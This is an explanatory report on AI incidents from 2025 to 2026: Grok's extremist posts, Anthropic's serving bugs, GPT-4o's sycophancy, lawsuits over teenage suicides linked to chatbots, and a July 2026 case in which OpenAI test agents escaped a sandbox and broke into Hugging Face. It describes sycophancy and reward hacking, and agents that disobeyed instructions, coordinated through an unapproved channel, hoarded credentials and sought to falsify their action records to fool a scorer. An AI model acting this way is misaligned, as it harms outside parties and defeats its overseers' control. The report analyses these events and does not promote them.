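Angus Johnston, a historian quoted in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025), called xAI's explanations "easily falsified" and rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. One well-known exchange gives him some support. It began when a troll account mocked children killed in a Texas flood. As Czopek describes it, that post contained no antisemitism for Grok to echo, though other posts in the thread may have. Grok added the remark about the account's Jewish-sounding surname.

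xAI's explanation doesn't address Grok's training. An instruction to offend the politically correct doesn't mention Jews or Hitler, so that connection must have come from the surrounding posts or from what the model had learned. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models like Grok first learn from unfiltered online text, and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material. An expert quoted in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* thought a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". Giving the same three instructions to other companies' models would be a useful test. If those models stayed civil, xAI could hardly claim that the fault was independent of its language model.

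A fault in Grok 4, released the day after the antisemitic posts, strengthens the case for looking at training. When people asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. Willison obtained the system prompt and the instructions for the search tool, and found no instruction to do this in either. xAI confirmed the behaviour, said the model was reasoning that it should align itself with the company, and mitigated the problem by adjusting the prompt.

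### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of erratic and poor answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced them to three overlapping faults:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the system shared out traffic.
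- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes gave high probability to tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces one at a time) that should hardly ever appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- **Lost tokens.** To choose each token, the software first finds the most probable candidates. An approximate shortcut for doing this sometimes dropped the most probable one of all, because of a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it.

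"Bug" is the right word for all three Anthropic problems, because the machines performed a different computation from the one the engineers had specified. Nobody wanted stray Thai characters, and explaining them requires no theory of human preference. Correcting the computation removed the cause.

Even so, the word leaves out some of Anthropic's decisions. The company had accepted an approximate method because it was faster, and its tests were too insensitive to catch the damage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Anthropic said it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Outsiders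 can't fully check that, but the symptoms look much more like broken software than an attempt to save money.

### What the word "bug" leaves out

In its two posts about GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote of issues and blind spots and promised to "realign the model's behavior". It did not use the word "bug", although Willison wrote of a "bug in ChatGPT's personality". Nor did it call the model misaligned, a term it would apply to some of its models in 2026.

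If a bug is a departure from what engineers specified, OpenAI has disclosed no bug in GPT-4o's training. Training made highly rated responses more likely, as designed, but the ratings were a poor guide to what users needed. In May, Grok followed its instructions, and the fault lay with whoever wrote them and with the review that failed to stop them. The July incident did begin with a bug, which restored retired text, but the model's response to that text needs a separate explanation.

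Developers can be more careful to distinguish programming mistakes from bad decisions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, separated three causes of complaints about the company's coding tool. It called a lower default level of reasoning "the wrong tradeoff", used "bug" for code that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and separately listed a prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. Only the second was a programming mistake, while the other two were choices that turned out badly.

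The developers can fairly claim to have responded quickly, and OpenAI can also claim candour. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It named a plausible cause and admitted that it had put user metrics above its testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch. These specifics helped engineers more than vague warnings about AI would have. xAI also published the instructions it blamed, though it said much less about the people and decisions behind them.

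Critics reply that a rollback removes one instance of sycophancy but leaves the cause. People tend to like agreement, so a company that trains on approval will keep getting flattery. Catastrophic-risk advocates can see this as a small case of reward hacking, in which the model learns to game people's judgement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly defines sycophancy to include responses that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". Critics of the industry put more weight on business incentives. Platformer warned that companies could tune flattery to keep people talking and show them more advertisements.

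OpenAI conceded much of the critics' explanation when it wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Unlike the critics, it treats approval as a useful signal that needs a counterweight. GG's sycophancy suggests that the counterweight was already too weak. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Better training can evidently reduce the problem, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim.

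The incentive behind OpenAI's April decision was still there in October 2025. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and that month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't show that OpenAI made its models more flattering again.

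### What later measurements show

Researchers mean several things by sycophancy and measure them separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests:

- **Giving way under pressure.** The researchers ask a factual question, object to the answer, and count how often a correct answer becomes an incorrect one. They call this regressive sycophancy.
- **Mirroring opinions.** The user states a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and the score is how often the model agrees.
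- **Social sycophancy.** This is excessive protection of the user's self-image, for instance by approving of bad behaviour.

The April episode mostly involved social sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems giving advice about personal relationships endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. The title of their paper in *Science*, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), links sycophantic AI to weaker "prosocial intentions" and greater dependence. Social sycophancy is therefore not limited to one withdrawn update, though a comparison with humans does not show whether newer models are better than GPT-4o was.

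For factual questions, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, where asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. That number overstates the problem if read as a rate of flattery, because some changes may have corrected mistakes. The paper also reports that wording a user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the score, and that many benchmarks rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against human perception. Scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared to show a trend from 2025 to 2026.

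The cause is also disputed. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Sharma and colleagues traced changed answers to training that rewards agreeable responses over correct ones, which is the critics' account. *Don't Blame The Preferences* rejects that diagnosis in its title and tests models at successive stages of training, a sensible way to settle the matter. If a model is sycophantic before any training on people's preferences, those preferences cannot be the whole cause.

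Friendliness is another possible source of the flattery. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 Nature paper which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI's Model Behavior team objected to HH, but it had spent years making ChatGPT sound less like a cautious robot and more like a warm friend. That work may be part of why GG flattered people before OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal.

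If developers remove sycophancy crudely, a model may also stop changing its answers when the user is right, as *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns. A developer that reports a lower rate of changed answers should therefore also report how often the model still accepts valid corrections.

Grok's record since 2025 is harder to measure but not encouraging. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X was urgently investigating new racist and hateful posts that Grok had produced in response to users' prompts. The cause may have differed from the one in July 2025, but xAI's earlier repairs to its prompts, code and review process did not prevent another episode.

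## Teenagers' suicides linked to chatbots

An overly agreeable chatbot is more dangerous when the person using it is a child in distress. Two deaths have dominated the argument about this. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to role-playing characters on an app called Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. Both families sued, and no court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

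### What the families allege and what is established

In October 2024, Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleges that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months and fell in love with one of its characters. She also alleges that characters had sexual conversations with him and that one encouraged his suicide. She says Google had earlier refused to release the founders' chatbot model, citing its safety policies.

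Much less than this has been established. Character.AI acknowledged that Setzer was a user. Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, but at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and nobody tested them at trial (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). By January 2026, Google and Character.AI had agreed "in principle" to settle several such cases (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case, leaving 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The court papers did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

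Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI doesn't dispute that the conversations took place, but it denies that they caused his death and says the family's excerpts lack context.

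Raine's case is still pending. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 others so that one court could manage their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*). In August Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

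### A defective product

The families' lawyers treat the deaths as a product safety failure. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the families, calls ChatGPT "dangerous and defective" and accuses OpenAI of designing it to exploit users' vulnerabilities and make them dependent. This resembles how AI ethics researchers interpret incidents, because it blames the company that chose to release the system.

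Two legal ideas do most of the work:

- **Design defect.** The product is unsafe even when the maker builds it exactly as planned. Courts typically ask whether it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For a chatbot, the alternative might be one that ends a conversation about suicide and directs the user to a person.
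- **Failure to warn.** The maker did not tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed what happened. Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff who proves that a defect caused harm does not have to prove that the maker was careless. But strict liability covers products, and courts don't usually count ideas or words as products. Character.AI's first defence, that its chatbot was a service rather than a product, would defeat the strict liability claims but still let Garcia sue for negligence. Its second defence, that the chatbot's output was protected speech, could defeat nearly all her claims, because the First Amendment protects most speech even when it leads a listener to do harm.

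Conway accepted neither defence in full. On speech, she agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice of its own when it leaves a decision to a language model. On products, Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over the app's lack of age checks and reporting tools, and over characters programmed with human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

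In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman rejects both parts of the ruling. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, so the only open question is who is speaking. He also calls the line between app and ideas illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He is probably right about the mannerisms. A character that types "uhm" to seem nervous is using words, and it is hard to see why this counts as design while its next sentence counts as expression. His objection is weaker for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations.

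The free-speech group FIRE asked Conway to let an appeals court consider the question immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that constitutional protection does not weaken when a speaker uses new technology. The case settled before any appeals court ruled, so Conway's answer remains one trial judge's provisional view. It does not bind the California court, where OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

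A product safety case traces the causes of one injury, so it can reveal omissions such as a missing warning, but it is less suited to counting the people the same design may have helped. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability would discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but less visible than their harms. Courts that compare a design's risks with its benefits can partly account for this problem, but nobody yet has good figures for the risks or the benefits.

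### A failure to protect children

Many parents and officials conclude that children should not have had access to these chatbots in the form they took. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Proposed remedies include age checks, parental controls, limits on romantic role-play and, for some products, a ban on use by minors.

Companies have adopted several of these measures. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025. OpenAI added parental controls that autumn, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

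Age checks alone would not have kept either boy off these chatbots. Character.AI's app was rated for ages 12 and over when Setzer used it, and OpenAI lets children use ChatGPT from age 13 with a parent's permission. An age check helps only if the company treats a 14-year-old differently from an adult. Goldman wrote that the First Amendment categorically forbids the government to require age checks online, but the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for pornographic sites in June 2025, about a month after Conway's ruling. It is less clear whether a state can require age checks for a general-purpose chatbot.

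New York and California passed the first laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to tell people they are talking to a machine. California's law also lets injured people sue, and it adds protections for users the operator knows to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. On the day he signed California's law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He feared the bill would amount to a total ban.

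On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as a way to keep people using it.

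OpenAI replied that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average does little to answer the accusation, which concerns a small number of heavy users. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

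Focusing on children leaves out adults, whose cases make up much of the litigation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court motion that discussed eight of the cases. Five involved deaths, and three of the dead were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, whom even a perfect teen mode would not have protected.

### A warning about misalignment

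Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), interprets Raine's death as evidence about AI in general. He set out the argument in an interview with The Guardian in September 2025 and, more fully, in the book:

1. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it, and they cannot fully predict or inspect what it learns.
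2. OpenAI tried to train ChatGPT to be helpful and to avoid harm. Nobody there wanted it to encourage a teenager's suicide.
3. If it did so anyway, training produced something other than what the company was aiming for.
4. The same gap between aim and result would be catastrophic in an AI much more capable than its makers.

The third step has some support. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange goes on. The behaviour the company had tried to instil did not hold up in the conditions where it mattered most.

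The families' lawyers dispute the second step. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents several of the families, told Focal News that the companies made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The Raines also allege that in 2024 OpenAI stopped instructing its chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm and instead told it to keep the user talking and feeling heard. If that is accurate, some of the chatbot's behaviour resulted from OpenAI's instructions.

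Soares and Bergman could both be partly right, because they are talking about different intentions. A company can intend a chatbot to be warm and engaging without intending anyone's death. It is still unresolved whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the warmth, and internal documents would be better evidence on that question than a theory of machine learning.

Soares's claim that the makers could not prevent the behaviour is harder to defend. Perhaps no one could have guaranteed that the model would always respond well. But if OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Raine's messages, the company had detected the danger and could have ended the conversation or alerted someone, regardless of what the model had learned. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for its predecessor. Soares could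 reply that repairs after a death would do little good if the first failure of a more powerful system kills everyone. That is a fair point about future systems, but he would be conceding that this problem was at least partly fixable.

Misalignment, in the narrow sense of a system not behaving as its developer intended, also fits ChatGPT better than Character.AI. ChatGPT was supposed to direct suicidal users to help. Character.AI sold characters that stayed in role, and much of what Garcia complains about, including their human mannerisms, was intended. The catastrophic-risk interpretation is little help in understanding those design decisions or deciding who should be liable for them.

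### Misuse or moral panic

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, blaming their son's "misuse" of ChatGPT for any part the chatbot played in his death. The company said he had broken its terms, which require parental permission for under-18s and forbid users to bypass its safety measures. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

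The argument about terms of use is weak. Product law generally expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager ignoring a free app's terms is very easy to foresee. The evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts matters more because it bears on whether he would have died anyway, but it is not decisive, since a product can worsen an existing risk. The repeated referrals could help either party. They show that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation.

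The same uncertainty affects Setzer's case. Garcia says her son's mental health declined after he started using Character.AI. This could have happened because the app harmed him, or because he was already becoming unwell and turned to it for comfort. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media.

Tech Justice Law's lawyers appear to have anticipated this problem in a suit they filed in October 2026 over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died that April. They stress that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If their account is right, it also suggests that the safeguards OpenAI added in 2025 were not enough. However, the lack of another known cause does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death, and OpenAI has not yet tested the account in court.

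Other critics see a familiar pattern of blaming new media for old problems. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts that Character.AI cited many cases in which courts dismissed claims that media had driven minors to suicide or homicide. One involved the game Dungeons & Dragons, which American campaigners in the 1980s blamed for suicides on very little evidence. Some claims about chatbots also rest on little evidence. JURIST notes that people have linked Character.AI to a school shooting because the attacker had used it, but the app had over 10 million downloads, so some violent people will have used it by chance.

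The comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a rulebook, can respond to someone who says he wants to die, and its reply may make things better or worse. It is also too early to call the reaction to these suicides a moral panic, because nobody has measured the harm.

Some defenders of the technology expect it to cause harm and argue that the harm is worth accepting. Altman told Politico in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him when she announced her suit and answered that "we refuse to accept that". Altman's argument is reasonable for cars or medicines, but regulators of those products have injury statistics to weigh against the benefits.

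### What 1.2 million people a week can show

The number people cite most often comes from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people

OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million is a good reason to care how ChatGPT responds, since even a small improvement could reach many people in danger. But the figure cannot show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely, because it includes no comparison with what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI would observe 1.2 million whether ChatGPT had lowered the number of these users planning suicide that week from 1.3 million or raised it from 1.1 million.

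It is even hard to tell whether 0.15% is high. American surveys find that a little over 1% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year, but 0.15% is a weekly figure. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they were different people every week. The survey figure falls within that range. Detection errors could also inflate the count, since software that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million.

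A randomized trial could answer part of the question. OpenAI could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and, with their consent, compare their medical and death records with those of users who get it later. This would need to be very large. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, to 11.2, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

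7.84 × (0.00014 + 0.000112) ÷ (0.00014 − 0.000112)² ≈ 2.5 million people

for a year. Few medical trials come anywhere near that, but ChatGPT has enough users. Counting hospital visits for self-harm, which are much more common than deaths, would reduce the number considerably.

A trial like this would test only the safeguard. To study whether people would be better off without chatbots, researchers might use Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. They could compare hospital visits before and after the ban among 17-year-olds, who lost access, and 18-year-olds, who kept it. A fall only among the 17-year-olds would suggest that the app had been doing harm. The result would be rough, because some teenagers lie about their age or move to another chatbot, but it would be better evidence than individual cases, however many there are.

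### Why courts and legislatures acted on product safety and child protection

Judges and legislators acted without waiting for such evidence, mostly on the product safety and child protection arguments, partly because those arguments fit existing law. A court can consider whether a product had a defect or lacked a warning without first deciding what a language model is. A bereaved family cannot use a damages claim to obtain Soares's preferred remedy, a halt to the race towards superintelligence.

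State consumer protection law also avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. A family has to show that a chatbot contributed to their child's death, while an attorney general can generally win by showing that a company misled the public about safety. The approach had just succeeded against Meta, which Levy reports agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks.

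Protecting children is popular across parties and with groups that otherwise disagree about AI. Legislators can require chatbots to remind users to take breaks without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. However, seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so support for that action was less balanced than some reports suggest by calling it "bipartisan."

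The misalignment argument has nevertheless started to appear in the state suits. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also complain of "rogue" agents acting against users' intentions, and that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands would restrict self-improving AI unless its developer can show it is aligned with human values. A consumer protection case about teenagers would be a strange way to govern AI research, and the states may find it hard to connect that remedy to the harm they allege.

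### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, two days before the states sued OpenAI (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). It is unclear how much the lawsuits, the loss of teenage users and ordinary competition each contributed. The bankruptcy shows a weakness of relying on liability, since people who win damages from an insolvent company usually have to wait for payment along with its other creditors. This is one reason it mattered that Garcia had also sued Google.

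The sale revived the argument about children, this time over their data, and forty-two attorneys general tried to block it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports their claim that the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company tried to keep secret who was behind one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, until the judge made disclosure a condition of its bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

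Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Google's 2024 licensing deal with Character.ai was reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

The new owner plans to keep the app running and will receive adults' chat histories. It will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, which meets the attorneys general's main objection, but withholding the data does not mean it will be deleted. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

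## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

The earlier incidents arose from what chatbots said or drew for users, but this one involved no user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on the two models got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its own models were.

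The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the intrusion the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish. Most commentators chose an interpretation in the last ten days of July, when OpenAI had published little more than a short statement. Far more evidence came out on 26 August, in a technical report by OpenAI and a separate report by three outside researchers.

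### Klonick's three narratives

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick sorted the early reactions by how people explained the event. Enthusiasts said it happened because OpenAI's models are so good. One of them, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI's team and called the episode "quite mind-blowing". People worried about human extinction gave the same explanation but were alarmed by it. A third group, including many security specialists, said it happened because OpenAI was bad at its job. Klonick mostly agrees with this third group.

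On this scheme, the enthusiasts and the catastrophic-risk advocates agree about what caused the intrusion but disagree about whether to be pleased. The critics of OpenAI's management disagree with both camps about the cause.

### "It only did what it was told"

A common objection to calling the agents misaligned was that OpenAI had asked them to hack. The blogger Scott Alexander answered it in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He acknowledged that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, and that some experts thought the test environment was badly built. But he argued that misalignment was always going to involve an AI doing what it was told. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction by turning the whole world into paperclips.

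Alexander also explains why the problem should appear now:

1. Early language models learned mainly to predict text. Critics concluded that such models had no goals and that the paperclip story was obsolete.
2. Companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they added training on coding, hacking and similar work, and rewarded success.
3. Training of that kind teaches a model to pursue success, including by means that nobody intended.
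4. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing success on a test in this way.

When he wrote this, Alexander assumed that OpenAI's instructions had not ruled out attacking other companies for the answers. The facts turned out to support his argument more strongly than that. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target program and warned that any other approach would fail. Read literally, these instructions ruled out the attack. In his follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander says the agents disobeyed their instructions but probably did what their training had rewarded.

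According to Klonick, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, argued that the breach demonstrates the threat from superintelligent AI, compared the most advanced models to biological weapons, and renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. The intrusion is good evidence that capable agents will break rules to finish a task, but weaker evidence that they would try to seize control from people. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a truly rogue one, which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents in July were still trying to pass a test. They looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was to fool an automated scorer, not a person.

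Other findings fit Miotti's worry better. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Catastrophic-risk advocates have long predicted that systems with ordinary goals would acquire resources like this.

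Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warned his own side against overclaiming. In a post quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend. If so, the incident could not show that such training fails. Evidence from August only partly addresses his suspicion. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was a finished product, so his explanation does not apply to it. OpenAI had not trained the research model solely to comply with any request, but it withheld some details of the training.

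### A "warning shot"

OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. By 26 August the company was calling their actions "misaligned", a word it had not used about ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, and the incident a "warning shot". Fortune had used the same phrase the day after the disclosure, in the headline *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI treats the intrusion as evidence that very capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that the problem is general. She writes that developers had expected an incident like this for years and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

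OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, a more candid explanation than most companies give. It also spreads the responsibility by saying the problem needs the whole industry's attention.

A remark by an anonymous OpenAI employee weakens the claim that this incident was the warning. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes the employee as saying that the episode felt like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. KQED reports that only a day before its announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which a company runs a model it does not fully trust. OpenAI had apparently already received several warnings before the July intrusion, which harmed another company.

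### Negligence

Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, called the intrusion "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, a security specialist at IANS Research, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, another security specialist, Junade Ali, said that OpenAI had given a hacking agent indirect access to the internet.

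Klonick, who quotes Guido and Williams, turns this into an argument about regulation. She says OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed an outside company to harm, all with no external oversight, no duty to disclose anything beforehand and no clear liability afterwards. She argues that one only has to believe AI companies are "ordinary firms that cut corners" to see the problem.

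Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She says talk of autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look unstoppable. But she has also called sandboxes "notoriously insecure", which supports her view that OpenAI should have expected trouble but makes the word "perfectly" hard to defend.

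The most developed version comes from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues at Princeton (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They summarize a report that replaces the word "misalignment" with "AI model hazards", which they define as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" that companies can be held accountable for. They argue that a model's actions result from human decisions, that OpenAI's managers set the goals and the limits, and that nothing suggests the agents could not be controlled. An investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may therefore help the company defend itself.

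Nguyen and colleagues describe the intrusion in the vocabulary of industrial accidents, where investigators ask what the operator knew and did, and need no theory about what the machine wanted. That is an advantage in court. However, this vocabulary leaves out an important difference for engineers, which is that the agents searched for another way out after a repair, while the contents of a leaking tank do not. OpenAI's staff blocked the known escape routes on 5 and 6 July, and the agents had found a new one by 8 July. OpenAI did stop them once it understood what was happening, so Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agents could be controlled, but ordinary repairs had not been enough.

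Some of what OpenAI switched off was also defensible, because a developer that wants to measure the most a model can do has to stop it from refusing. Beth Barnes of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for running such tests at all, since it could have skipped them and reported no worrying ability (Astral Codex Ten quotes her at length). But the same reasoning doesn't justify leaving out monitoring, because a monitor that doesn't intervene does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, but did not run them on these tests.

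### An advertisement

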